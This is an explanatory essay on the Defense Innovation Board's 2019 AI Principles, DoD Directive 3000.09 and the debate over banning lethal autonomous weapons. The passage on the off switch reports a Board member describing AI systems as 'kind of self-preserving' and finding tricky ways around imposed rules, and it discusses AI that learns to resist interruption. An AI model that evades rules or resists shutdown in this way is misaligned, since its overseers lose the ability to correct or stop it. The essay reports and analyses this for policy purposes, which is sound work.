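# The Defense Innovation Board's AI Principles and the Debate over Lethal Autonomous Weapons

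## The 2012 Directive and the campaign for a ban, 2012 to 2018

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, proposed its *AI Principles*, five ethical principles for the military use of artificial intelligence. For weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, the Board kept the standard that the Department of Defense had used since 2012, which requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not call for a ban. Campaigners had been pressing governments for more than six years for a treaty that would keep a person in control of every attack.

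### The Directive and its definitions

The standard comes from DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (the Directive), which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed on 21 November 2012. No other government had yet announced a policy on such weapons. Most of the Directive's fifteen pages cover testing, design and who is responsible for what. One stated purpose is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning uses of force that damage people or things the operators did not mean to hit, or that harm civilians beyond what the law of war (the international law on conduct in armed conflict) permits. The Directive lists human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys, enemy tampering with suppliers and unforeseen battlefield situations among the possible causes of failure. It treats autonomy mainly as a source of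 accidents and does not address the campaigners' question of whether a machine should make the choice to kill at all.

The definitions depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Some of these systems are human-supervised, meaning an operator can stop them before they do unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected.

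Selection has a narrow meaning here, so a semi-autonomous weapon may do much else on its own. It may find, track and identify possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, time the shot and steer itself to impact. The category includes homing missiles that lock on only after launch, provided crews follow procedures that make it likely the seeker will detect only targets the operator chose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the operator's role matters more than the sophistication of the technology. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on whether it chooses its own targets, however simple or advanced it is.

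The rule on appropriate levels of human judgment applies to all of these weapons, but the Department did not define "appropriate". Other requirements give the rule some content, though together they do not require a person to approve each attack. Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If the weapon cannot finish an engagement in the time its commander intended, it must break off or request more human input. The people who use it must comply with the law of war.

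### Senior review

Most weapons with some autonomy go through the Department's ordinary acquisition process. The Directive adds a more demanding senior review for any weapon whose intended use falls outside three exemptions.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt whatever kind of force they apply, but one mounted on an unmanned craft must not choose targets itself if it loses contact with its operator. Human-supervised autonomous weapons are exempt when they defend a manned base, ship, vehicle or aircraft against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and they may not select humans as targets. The Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship, is the usual example. The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as in some kinds of electronic attack.

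Take, then, a drone that circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. No operator picked the radar, the drone is not defending a base, and its warhead is certainly kinetic. It needs senior review. Under the 2012 text its sponsors must win the approval of three people: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. The same three must approve it twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. (The 2023 revision changed the list of signatories.)

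At the first stage, officials review a design and a set of plans. They must confirm that the design allows for appropriate levels of human judgment and guards against failure and loss of control, that a plan for realistic testing exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second stage, they review an actual weapon. They must confirm that the equipment, doctrine and training have been shown to let operators exercise that judgment, that the test results are in, that operators have adequate training, and that lawyers have completed a further review.

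In cases of "urgent military operational need," the three officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive any requirement of the policy review except the legal review. Testing and training requirements can therefore be waived. The waiver clause does not cover the general rule on human judgment, which is in a different part of the Directive.

The Directive did not cover cyber operations, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also bound only the Department of Defense, so it did not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which was flying its own armed drones.

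### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The 2012 directive does not forbid autonomous weapons that kill people. The Department may field one after two rounds of signatures. The directive also does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each engagement before the weapon fires, and the phrase does not appear in its text. Press accounts have often said otherwise, and the Congressional Research Service was still correcting them in March 2026, when it wrote that, "contrary to a number of news reports", US policy does not prohibit these weapons.

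Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), a briefing by one of the leading groups behind the call for a ban, also describes the Directive as "in effect a moratorium" and credits it with a basic requirement that a human be "in the loop" for lethal decisions. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, its partner in that work, told diplomats that the policy generally prohibited the weapons for five to ten years. The Directive's exemptions determine whether a weapon goes through ordinary or senior review, but this reading treats them as limits on what is allowed, so that autonomous weapons may use only non-lethal force and senior review looks like a loophole in a prohibition. The five to ten years come from an administrative clause that required the Department to renew, cancel or recertify the Directive within five years. Otherwise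 it would expire after ten, and the requirement for senior review would end too.

Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reached the opposite conclusion within a week of the signing. Gubrud, who also favored a ban, saw a presumption that the United States would go ahead and build, deploy and use autonomous weapons. That is nearer the text, though American diplomats would not accept it either. Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, told a UN meeting in Geneva that the Directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" future systems. (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems, and the CCW is the treaty under which the meeting took place.)

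Two of Human Rights Watch's complaints are valid however one interprets the Directive. The Department never defined what counts as an urgent operational need, and it is hard to know what requiring an "appropriate" level of judgment rules out. For example, the Directive gives no way to tell whether one operator overseeing a dozen supervised weapons would meet the standard.

### The Campaign and the Geneva talks

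The Directive appeared two days after *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic that was the first long case by a non-governmental organization for banning what it called fully autonomous weapons. Its central claim was that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, as the law of war requires, because doing so takes some grasp of the other person's intentions, which a robot could not have. The report also raised the question of who would answer for an unlawful killing if no human had decided on it. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous even under human supervision if that supervision was so limited as to be nominal.

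Representatives of seven organizations had already met in New York on 19 October 2012 and founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the Campaign), which launched in London the following April. Several members had worked on the treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. The laser ban was the encouraging precedent, since governments had adopted it pre-emptively in 1995. The Campaign's *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) called for a similar pre-emptive ban, through a treaty and national laws, on the development, production and use of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

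The Campaign's position was closer to the Department's policy than the slogans suggested, at least on defensive systems. Human Rights Watch did not intend its ban to cover systems like Phalanx, which the Directive also regulates lightly. The dispute was over weapons that went beyond these, which the Campaign wanted to ban and the Department wanted to review case by case.

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, called for national moratoria. That November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Eighty-seven states attended the first meeting, in Geneva in May 2014. Two more informal meetings followed, and in 2017 the talks moved to a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In *Report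 on Activities* (2016), Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, counted fourteen states in favor of a pre-emptive ban by April 2016. The Convention works by consensus, so these states could not adopt a ban on their own.

### Judgment or control

Much of the argument in Geneva was about the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a British member of the Campaign, proposed a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under such control. The group did not at first say how much control that was. In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), it told governments that the key question was at what point human control ceases to be meaningful. In 2016 Richard Moyes of Article 36 offered the Geneva meeting some elements of an answer: the technology must be predictable and reliable, the people using it must have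 accurate information about the objective and the setting, they must be able to judge and act in time, and someone must be accountable.

At the first Geneva meeting, most of the states that spoke stressed meaningful human control, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), while the United States referred to "appropriate" judgment. Researchers at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". This left it unclear whether the human was supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

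In April 2016 Meier, speaking for the United States, told the third meeting that many delegations found the term subjective. His more important objection was that the relationship between people and machine extends through the whole development and use of a weapon and "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target". The United States therefore preferred to speak of appropriate levels of human judgment, which its delegation explained in a three-page statement the next day.

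The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes "appropriate" as a flexible word because no single level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare, the circumstances of the operation and the particular function inside the weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. A Phalanx, for example, hits incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a gunner could. The paper also says the Directive reflects "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" that make targeting "decisions", which should have ended the belief that the Directive keeps a human in the loop.

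They also argued that a person can control a weapon while exercising hardly any judgment, as when an operator reflexively presses a button to approve whatever strike the machine recommends. This is a good argument against control as a standard, but a much weaker one against *meaningful* control, since Moyes had asked for information and timely judgment, and Human Rights Watch had refused to count nominal supervision as supervision.

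Another of the paper's examples is closer to the real disagreement. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon into an enemy headquarters complex and programs it to stay inside the boundary. The United States sees this as similar to shelling the complex with artillery, because a person has judged the whole area a lawful target before the weapon carries out its strikes. Whether this meets Article 36's test depends on what counts as an individual attack. A human controlled the attack if it consists of the decision to send the weapon in, but not if each strike inside the boundary is a separate attack. A treaty on meaningful human control would have to settle that question, while the Directive leaves the Department to decide it for each weapon.

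The chair of the 2016 meeting tried to combine the two formulas as "appropriate human involvement", which Wareham found awkward. Two years later, Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that virtually all states now wanted to maintain human control over the use of force, though they worded this differently. The United States still did not accept the word "control". In its August 2018 paper, it called the emphasis on control misplaced and opposed setting any new international standard.

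### Project Maven

The subject reached the Board through Project Maven, an early Pentagon effort to use AI to identify suspected militants, possibly as targets for drone strikes. Strictly speaking, the project was not about autonomous weapons. Google was working on it, and in 2018 some 4,000 Google employees signed a petition asking the company to stop. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and pledged not to develop AI for weapons.

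Klare (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, connects the protest directly to the Board's study. The Department needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more refusals, so Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis asked the Board to draft ethical principles for military AI. Klare also sees the study as a response of sorts to the Campaign. He says the Board's work took fifteen months, which would date the request to about July 2018. The Board's chairman was Eric Schmidt, until recently the executive chairman of Google's parent company.

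Under the Directive, software that finds possible targets for people to choose from does not make a weapon autonomous, and it would not have triggered senior review. Google employees had still objected to such software. Principles meant to regain their support had to cover far more than the Directive did, so the Board's remit covered the Department's use of AI as a whole.

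## What the Board wrote in 2019 about autonomous weapons and human judgment

On 31 October 2019 the Board released a short report and a much longer supporting document. The short report sets out five principles and twelve recommendations, none of which mentions autonomous weapons. The Board's views on these weapons are in the supporting document, fairly often in its footnotes.

### The study and the vote

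Schmidt gave the work to the Board's science and technology subcommittee, whose members wrote the supporting document with Heather Roff, an outside specialist in the ethics of autonomous weapons. The document describes closed expert sessions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford in early 2019, and public hearings at the last two. The experts included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI), an adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Campaign's representative in Silicon Valley, and Klare, who later wrote about the study for the Arms Control Association. Board member Michael McQuade said that some of the people the Board heard believed AI had no ethical use at all, according to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*.

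More than twenty generals, admirals and senior civilians then cross-examined the draft. The Board wrote that their comments helped it protect the ethical use of AI "without compromising mission effectiveness", a concern that returns in its footnote on off switches. It had started with 25 draft principles, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*, and it ended with five:

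- Responsible: people exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and answer for how the Department builds and uses AI, and for the results.
- Equitable: the Department takes deliberate steps against unintended bias that would harm people.
- Traceable: technical experts understand how the systems work, and others can audit the methods and data behind them.
- Reliable: each system has a defined domain of use, and testers check its safety, security and robustness there for as long as it is in service.
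- Governable: systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and either people or automatic mechanisms can shut down a system that misbehaves.

The second principle is less about weapons than one might expect. The Board avoided the word "fair" because the Department does not want its fights to be fair. It also asked for some bias in targeting systems, towards enemy combatants and away from civilians.

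Twelve members took part in the final meeting at Georgetown University, five of them by telephone. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that the principles passed "with all in favor". The vote did not bind the Department. FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense* quoted Schmidt as saying that day, "This is our proposal to them, this is not their policy."

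### Why the Board kept AI apart from autonomy

The Board wrote that AI "is not the same thing as autonomy". It used "AI" to mean a range of information-processing techniques for pursuing a goal, from hand-written expert systems to machine learning. With autonomy, the Board said, "it is the behavior that is autonomous", and in the Directive's sense this depends only on whether a weapon chooses its own targets.

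Some of the Board's examples are quite old. An Army Claymore mine rigged to a tripwire fires at whoever walks into the wire. Nobody selects the victim, and the mine contains no AI. Taken literally, the definition would make it an autonomous weapon, but the Directive excludes mines, so the policy does not apply. (If a soldier sets the Claymore off by hand, a person has chosen the target and the question does not arise.)

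Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner were U.S. Air Force drones designed to attack radars. The programs ended in 1984 and 1989, before full deployment, but Israel's Harpy does the same job and is in service. The Board counts all three as autonomous weapons under the Directive, a category that doesn't require AI. The radar-hunting drone used above to illustrate senior review was essentially a Harpy.

Sea Hunter, a crewless Navy ship for finding submarines, is the opposite case. It is autonomous in the ordinary sense that it sails itself, and it may use AI, but it carries no weapons. The Directive does not apply to unarmed craft, so Sea Hunter needs no senior review.

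The Directive and the principles therefore cover different things. The Directive covers a Harpy without AI, but the principles, strictly speaking, do not. The principles cover Sea Hunter if it uses AI, but the Directive does not. Both cover a weapon that uses AI to choose its own targets.

The line between AI and autonomy is less clear than the examples suggest. The Board's definition of AI covers expert systems and symbolic logic, so it could include a drone that compares radar signals with a stored list. The Board also conceded in a footnote that such a minimal definition of autonomy makes it hard to tell an autonomous machine from an automatic one. It called the difference between selecting a target and merely detecting one "open for discussion". Leaving this open is awkward because the boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on it, and often the need for senior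 review does too. The Board expected the distinction between AI and autonomy to blur as the Department combined them, and it advised the Department to study the two together.

Keeping them apart did let the Board write principles for all military AI without reopening the Directive. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* noted that the Board did not address when, if ever, an algorithm may decide to kill someone. McQuade told reporters that the Board cared as much about non-combat uses of AI as about combat uses.

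### "A standard to continue using"

The first principle takes its central phrase from the Directive. The Defense Innovation Board called the Directive's rule on appropriate levels of human judgment "a standard to continue using", but changed the wording. The Directive requires designers to build weapons that *allow* commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. The Board wrote that human beings *should exercise* appropriate judgment, and left out the reference to force.

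The first change makes the standard stricter, because operators who approve every target without thinking are not exercising judgment, even if their weapon satisfies a design rule. The second change extends the standard to all military AI, including the kind of software that Google's employees had objected to in Project Maven. It also weakens the standard, because the Board accepted that AI may replace human judgment in parts of some jobs, such as logistics planning and personnel decisions, and in those jobs an "appropriate" level could be very low.

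The Board sounded stricter on weapons, at least in footnote 24, where it wrote that the Department of Defense's Directive requires autonomous systems to enable appropriate levels of human judgment and that they "do not replace human judgment". The first part is a fair paraphrase, but the second has no counterpart in the Directive, which requires only that the design allow people to exercise judgment.

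Whether a Harpy passes the stricter test depends on what "judgment" means. A commander decides to send it over a certain area, but the drone picks which radar to attack. If judgment includes the choice of each target, the footnote rules out a weapon that the Board had used two pages earlier as an ordinary example of what the Directive covers. The footnote makes better sense if the Board meant legal judgment. The Board goes on to explain that the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm and take precautions fall on commanders and operators, since a weapon cannot have duties. On that reading, a Harpy is acceptable as long as someone makes those judgments before launch. Whatever the Board intended, it left the "not replace" wording out of the principle, so the Department could adopt all five principles without accepting the stricter test.

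### Who is responsible, and what they must know

The Defense Innovation Board wrote that AI systems are tools without legal or moral agency, so responsibility has to rest with people. It arranged the responsible people in three nested layers. For this idea it cited briefing papers that Roff had written for diplomats in 2016, one of them with Moyes of Article 36. The Board kept the American standard of human judgment and supported it with an argument from the literature on meaningful human control.

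The Board wrote that, before hostilities, responsibility lies with the people who have authority over a system's design, purchase, testing and training. Their authority often overlaps, and in the Board's experience officials tend to trace who was responsible only after something has gone wrong, "when it is too late". The Board wanted contractors, program managers and the Department's leaders to settle who is responsible from the outset.

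During hostilities, responsibility passes to commanders and operators, who act under the law of war, their rules of engagement and their orders. The Board asked for a command structure that defines what each of them is responsible for, and communications reliable enough for it to work.

After hostilities, the military can discipline its own members for violations. Under international law, the United States is also responsible as a state for any wrongful act its armed forces commit. The government protects some defense suppliers from liability when their products harm third parties, and the Board warned that this may encourage them to take more risks with AI.

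A commander can be responsible only if she knows enough. The Board listed what this takes: information about how the system behaves, relevant training, and intelligence and awareness of the situation. It compared her position to that of someone giving consent, which philosophers usually regard as valid only when it is voluntary, intentional and informed. An operator may simply be following orders, so the commander's choice is the one that must be voluntary. Her choice must also not be accidental or arbitrary, and she must have the information that the circumstances allow. For a Harpy, this would presumably mean knowing which signals it attacks and how long it stays in the air, and having recent intelligence on what else in the area gives off similar signals.

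This is close to what Moyes had asked for in Geneva. But the Board did not say whether the commander needs such knowledge for each attack or only for the operation as a whole, the point on which the United States and Article 36 differed.

Machine learning makes the condition harder to meet. The Board warned that when a system has learned some of its components from data, people may find it difficult to tell that it is failing or has strayed outside its domain of use. It called traditional testing techniques "insufficient" for software that keeps learning after deployment, and said that adequate testing of many interacting AI systems "may in fact be impossible". Commanders cannot know how a weapon will behave if testing could not establish it. This implies that nobody should field such a weapon, and the Board came close to saying so at the end of its chapter on the principles, where it wrote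 that the Department "should not use that system" if full deployment may lead to unintended harm.

The scheme still has a gap. If the designers were careful, the commander was well informed, and the weapon did something nobody could have foreseen, there may be no one to discipline, which leaves only the state responsible. That partly answers the question *Losing Humanity* raised in 2012, but it does not identify a responsible person.

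### Off-ramps and circuit breakers

The Board also thought that exercising appropriate judgment requires options. People need to be able to decide whether to use force and how much, and they need "off-ramps", or ways to back out of an escalating confrontation. These are usually political or diplomatic, and they take time to devise and communicate. People might not have that time when AI systems are responding to an adversary's AI systems. The Board mentioned the danger of a "flash war", and thought that software in cyber operations was more likely than physical machines to escalate this way.

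The Defense Innovation Board modeled its remedy on the circuit breakers that the Securities and Exchange Commission introduced to halt stock trading when prices hit set thresholds. It suggested that the military equivalents might include limits on the type or amount of force a system may use, separation of AI cyber systems from one another, and several layers of authorization for some operations.

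The comparison is limited because an exchange can stop every trader at once, whereas an American circuit breaker stops only American systems. Other states would need circuit breakers too, and a commander under attack may not want to be the first to stop. The Board came closest to addressing this problem when it recommended that the Department study escalation and "opportunities for positive-sum commitments between nations".

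The Board was more guarded about nuclear weapons. In a footnote to this passage, it described a 2019 proposal by two scholars with Air Force connections for an AI-based nuclear command system similar to Russia's "dead hand". It reported that Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the director of the Department's Joint AI Center, had publicly said they personally opposed deploying any such system, but it did not add its own view.

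### The off switch

Debate at the October meeting centered on the fifth principle and the issue described in the minutes as the "off switch question". In the draft, the Board asked for systems able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that showed unintended behavior, but did not specify who or what would do this.

Danny Hillis, a computer theorist, thought this too vague. He said that AI systems develop behavior that their designers find very hard to predict, and that some of it is "kind of self-preserving". He had seen such systems find "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them". He wanted the principle to state explicitly that a human can deactivate any of the Department's AI systems if necessary. According to Defense Daily (2019), Schmidt then proposed wording that covered deactivation by either people or machines, and the members agreed to it. The final text calls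 for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation".

The adopted principle included the word "human" but did not guarantee that humans could deactivate a system, as Hillis had asked. Because of the "or", an automatic cut-off would satisfy the principle on its own. C4ISRNET reported that the amendment emphasized a way for humans to deactivate a system, but this described Hillis's request more accurately than the text the members adopted. McQuade told reporters afterwards that the important thing was to detect unintended behavior and deactivate the system, and that whether people or a machine did so was "probably not as relevant".

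There are good reasons to want an automatic switch as well. Milo Medin, a Board member from Google, explained that it need not be intelligent. According to Breaking Defense, he had in mind ordinary software with fixed rules that monitors the less predictable AI, or hardware that makes certain actions physically impossible. A human switch is also useless if the enemy has jammed the link to the operator. Klare reports that the Arms Control Association had asked the Board for both human control over all weapons and automatic deactivation of autonomous systems that lose contact with their operators.

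The 2012 Directive already required clear procedures for trained operators to switch off a weapon's functions, but it did not specify that this must be possible after launch. The amended principle also left that question open. In footnote 85, the Board wrote that it was "worth discussing" whether people should be able to disable every AI system completely, and it gave two considerations as the reason for its wording. The first was that the Department already has weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or recall after a certain point, and "setting a higher bar for AI systems could constrain the Department". The second was that worries about AI systems learning to disobey commands "are not unreasonable".

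The argument from existing weapons is weaker than it looks. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but it goes where someone aimed it and lands within a minute or so. A weapon that searches for targets can keep choosing them for hours after its operators realize their mistake. The comparison is fair for a missile in the last seconds of flight, and a rule requiring complete shut-off in every case would be hard to apply. The Board could have required an off switch for weapons that are still searching and exempted those already committed to a target, but it did not consider this distinction.

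The supporting document also discusses how to build systems that people can interrupt safely. A system that learns from rewards may learn the wrong lesson from being switched off, which is close to what worried Hillis. The Board cited work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that such systems can learn to behave optimally despite interruptions. The Board also wanted AI systems in high-risk uses to recognize when they have left their intended domain, and then to stop or ask a person for guidance.

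In the same passage the Board wrote that "humans cannot be 'in the loop' all the time", because of the scale and speed of the interactions and the cost of supervision. It was writing about AI systems in general, and it immediately added that humans remain the responsible agents. Still, the statement fits the Directive, which never required a human in the loop. Federal News Network reported that Schmidt said on the day of the vote that there is a line the military should not cross "because it would violate this notion of a human in the loop". His comment fits the Board's statement less well, and neither the principles nor the Directive contains such a line.

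### Leaving "appropriate" open

Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* observed that the Board did not try to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more precisely, and that it agreed with the Department's reason for leaving the phrase open, which was that no single level suits every case. American diplomats had made this argument in Geneva, and the Board quoted their 2016 statement at length. The Board also applied the argument to AI as a whole, a changing technology that the Department uses in even more varied ways.

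Brookings is right about the phrase, although the Board did say more than the Department had about the conditions that must accompany it. The Board said that commanders need certain kinds of knowledge and some way to back down, and that the systems they use need a way to shut off. But it gave no way to tell when the level of judgment is too low, so its report doesn't make it any easier to decide whether one operator overseeing a dozen supervised weapons is enough.

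The variety of weapons is a good reason not to set one level of human judgment for all of them, but it does not explain why the Board set none for any of them, even a familiar type such as the Harpy. The Board asked the Joint AI Center to classify the Department's uses of AI by their ethical, safety and legal risks, with greater caution where the technology is immature or the consequences are grave. Brookings considered this one of the Board's most consequential proposals. Such a classification could assign a minimum level of human judgment to each class of weapon, but the Board did not ask for this.

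## Why the Board did not call for a ban, and what ban advocates answered

The Defense Innovation Board never explained why it did not call for a ban. In footnote 16 of its supporting document, it acknowledged comments from people who wanted autonomous weapons "preemptively banned under international law" and referred readers to Appendix III "for further discussion". But that appendix, six pages on the law of war, does not discuss a ban, and the Board did not return to the subject elsewhere.

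This is odd, because the Board also wrote that its principles were not designed "to gloss over contentious issues or to restrict the Department's capabilities". Perhaps it thought a treaty was outside its remit, since the Department had asked for principles to govern its own use of AI and does not make treaties. But the Board wrote that the Department helps to develop international norms, including on "whether there ought to be any regulation on particular applications". It did not take up that question, though it evidently considered it a proper one for the Department.

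A reader can still piece together a case against a ban from Appendix III and a few other passages. It has four premises: existing law already covers new weapons, legal duties bind people rather than weapons, no single rule suits every system, and new technology may spare civilians. The Board took the first two from the Department's own *Law of War Manual* and the last two mainly from US statements in Geneva. The Board's contribution was mostly to extend these premises to military AI in general.

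These authorities are not independent of one another. The Board explains that the Manual reflects work done in 2012 in connection with the Directive, and that Department lawyers helped draft four of the American papers for Geneva. The appendix cites nobody who favors a treaty. On this question the Board, though an independent committee, repeated the Department's legal position without testing it.

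### Who put the other side to the Board

The Board heard from the other side in closed sessions. Participants included Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Klare of the Arms Control Association, Lucy Suchman, who studies the sociology of technology at Lancaster University, and Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign, which was campaigning for the treaty that the Board left out. The Board thanked the participants by name and noted that they and their organizations did not necessarily endorse the result.

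Members of the public could speak at Carnegie Mellon on 14 March 2019 and at Stanford on 25 April. VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics* counts another public session at Harvard, but the Board had to cancel it because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the required notice. About two dozen people spoke at Stanford for up to five minutes each, including Kosmyna, Suchman and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who had joined calls for a ban.

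The Defense Innovation Board's *Public Comments* (2019) collects written submissions, including one from Walsh, a long paper from the Red Cross committee and a shorter statement from the Arms Control Association. The association wanted weapons to disarm themselves or return to base if they lost contact with their operators. It also asked the United States to propose immediate negotiations on a binding agreement to ensure meaningful human control over all AI-equipped weapons and over nuclear launch systems.

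Not every supporter of a ban asked the Board for one. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a ban, and more than 4,000 AI researchers had signed it by the time of the Stanford session. Yet the institute's *Comments for DIB meeting* (2019) makes eleven recommendations, none of them for a ban. The institute asked the Department to keep the Directive's standard of appropriate human judgment and to promote it to allies and adversaries. It presented this as a way to preserve "human judgment and control", although American diplomats had defended the standard in Geneva as an alternative to control. Presumably the institute was asking for what it thought the Board could deliver. It also wanted a stricter Directive, with much higher standards of predictability for AI in weapons, and tests designed to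 provoke a system into recommending an unethical attack, such as one on rocket launchers that an enemy had placed at a school.

Roff, who helped write the report, had worked on meaningful human control. She and Moyes wrote a briefing paper on it in 2016. Her other paper that year was titled *Meaningful Human Control or Appropriate Human Judgment?*, the choice that divided the Campaign from the Department. The Board cited the papers only for its layers of responsibility and did not discuss the choice.

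### Existing law and new weapons

The Department argues in the Manual that the law of war anticipates new technology, because its rules often do not mention particular technical means. For instance, a cyber attack that causes the same physical damage as a bomb falls under the same rules. The Defense Innovation Board wrote that a "similar point" applies to AI. When a weapon uses AI, the rules on attacks still apply, and lawyers must still check that the weapon is not inherently indiscriminate or calculated to cause unnecessary suffering.

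The Red Cross committee agreed with all of this and called compliance with existing rules "a minimum requirement", but asked whether those rules were sufficient for weapons with such unusual characteristics, or whether states needed to clarify or supplement them. This is a good reply, because general rules can cover a weapon without making a specific rule redundant. The law of war already applied to blinding lasers when governments decided to ban them in 1995.

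The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) went further and argued that existing law already points towards a ban. It relied on the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war that appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The Campaign held that nobody should develop weapons that conflict with these, and asked governments to codify this for autonomous weapons. But the clause is so general that the Department could answer that a weapon that kills fewer civilians serves humanity. The Campaign's request for codification also suggests that the clause does not settle the matter by itself.

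### Duties that bind people

*Losing Humanity* argued in 2012 that a robot could not tell a civilian from a fighter as the law requires. The Department answers in the Manual that the law places this duty on people. An object cannot have obligations, so a weapon does not have to be able to judge whether its target is lawful or whether civilian deaths would be excessive. The person who uses it must make those judgments, and must not use it if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. That person may also have to take extra precautions with a more autonomous weapon, such as monitoring it or building in a timer that deactivates it.

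The Red Cross committee started from the same premise, that the rules address humans, but concluded that humans must therefore keep enough control over weapons to make the judgments the rules demand. It argued that they cannot transfer this responsibility to "a machine, a piece of software or an algorithm". The Campaign also sees no conflict between holding humans responsible and seeking a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomes draft wording in Geneva that responsibility cannot pass to machines, and its *Box IV* (2026), a statement from the same day, calls for turning the draft into a binding treaty.

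The two sides disagree about how much a commander must know about an attack to have judged it. Suppose she sends a weapon to search the outskirts of a town for armored vehicles for six hours. She does not know which vehicles it will find or who will be standing beside them when it strikes, so at launch she can only estimate how many civilians such a mission is likely to harm. Under the Manual, a careful estimate may be enough. The Red Cross committee wanted internationally agreed limits on a weapon's targets, surroundings, range and time in operation, which would keep her estimate closer to what happens. Some of these limits resemble precautions in the Manual, but the Manual lets the user decide which precautions are feasible.

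C4ISRNET (2019) reported that Kosmyna raised a related problem at Stanford. She said these weapons create an "accountability gap", in which it is unclear whether the programmer, the machine or the commander would answer for an unlawful killing. She also asked whether commanders were "willing and able to understand how the system works". The Board's layers of responsibility and its list of what a commander must know partly address these concerns.

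### Mines as a precedent

In the Manual, the Department uses the example of mines to show that duties on people are enough. It calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons and points out that nobody has ever required a mine to determine whether it may lawfully explode. The Board reproduced the passage without comment.

The statement is accurate, but mines are an awkward example. In 1997 governments concluded a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches them or comes near. More than 160 states had joined it by 2019. These governments did not think the legal duties of the soldiers who laid the mines were sufficient. The treaty even makes human control the test in some cases. A soldier may fire a Claymore by remote control but may not rig it to a tripwire.

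Campaigners knew this history well. Jody Williams, the founding coordinator of the campaign against landmines, appeared with Wareham at the Campaign's press conference at the United Nations on 21 October 2019, ten days before the Board voted (photograph in Common Dreams, 2022).

Mines do not prove the campaigners' case either. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines but not sea mines or anti-vehicle mines. A major reason for the ban was that mines go on killing civilians for decades after a war, whereas a Harpy looks for radars and runs out of fuel within hours. But the Department was using mines to show that the law regulates the user instead of banning the weapon, and most governments decided that this was not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them.

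### One rule for every weapon

The Board repeated the American argument that no one standard of human judgment can fit every weapon. This is a strong argument against a single rule, but a treaty could contain several. In August 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) told diplomats that meaningful human control "requires both prohibitions and positive obligations". A treaty with both could outlaw some weapons and attach conditions to others. It could also use limits like those the Red Cross committee suggested to distinguish a weapon that attacks equipment in an empty desert from one that attacks people in a town.

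The American argument is stronger against the Arms Control Association's rule on lost contact. Some torpedoes and missiles find their targets after launch and may have no radio link while doing so. Under the rule, an enemy could also disarm American drones by jamming them. The 2012 Directive has a narrower rule, under which a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft must not choose new targets after losing contact. This prevents much of what the association feared without making every weapon depend on a radio link. The Board's fifth principle contains neither rule. It provides for shutting off systems that behave in unintended ways, but a weapon that has lost contact may still be behaving as intended.

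### Sparing civilians

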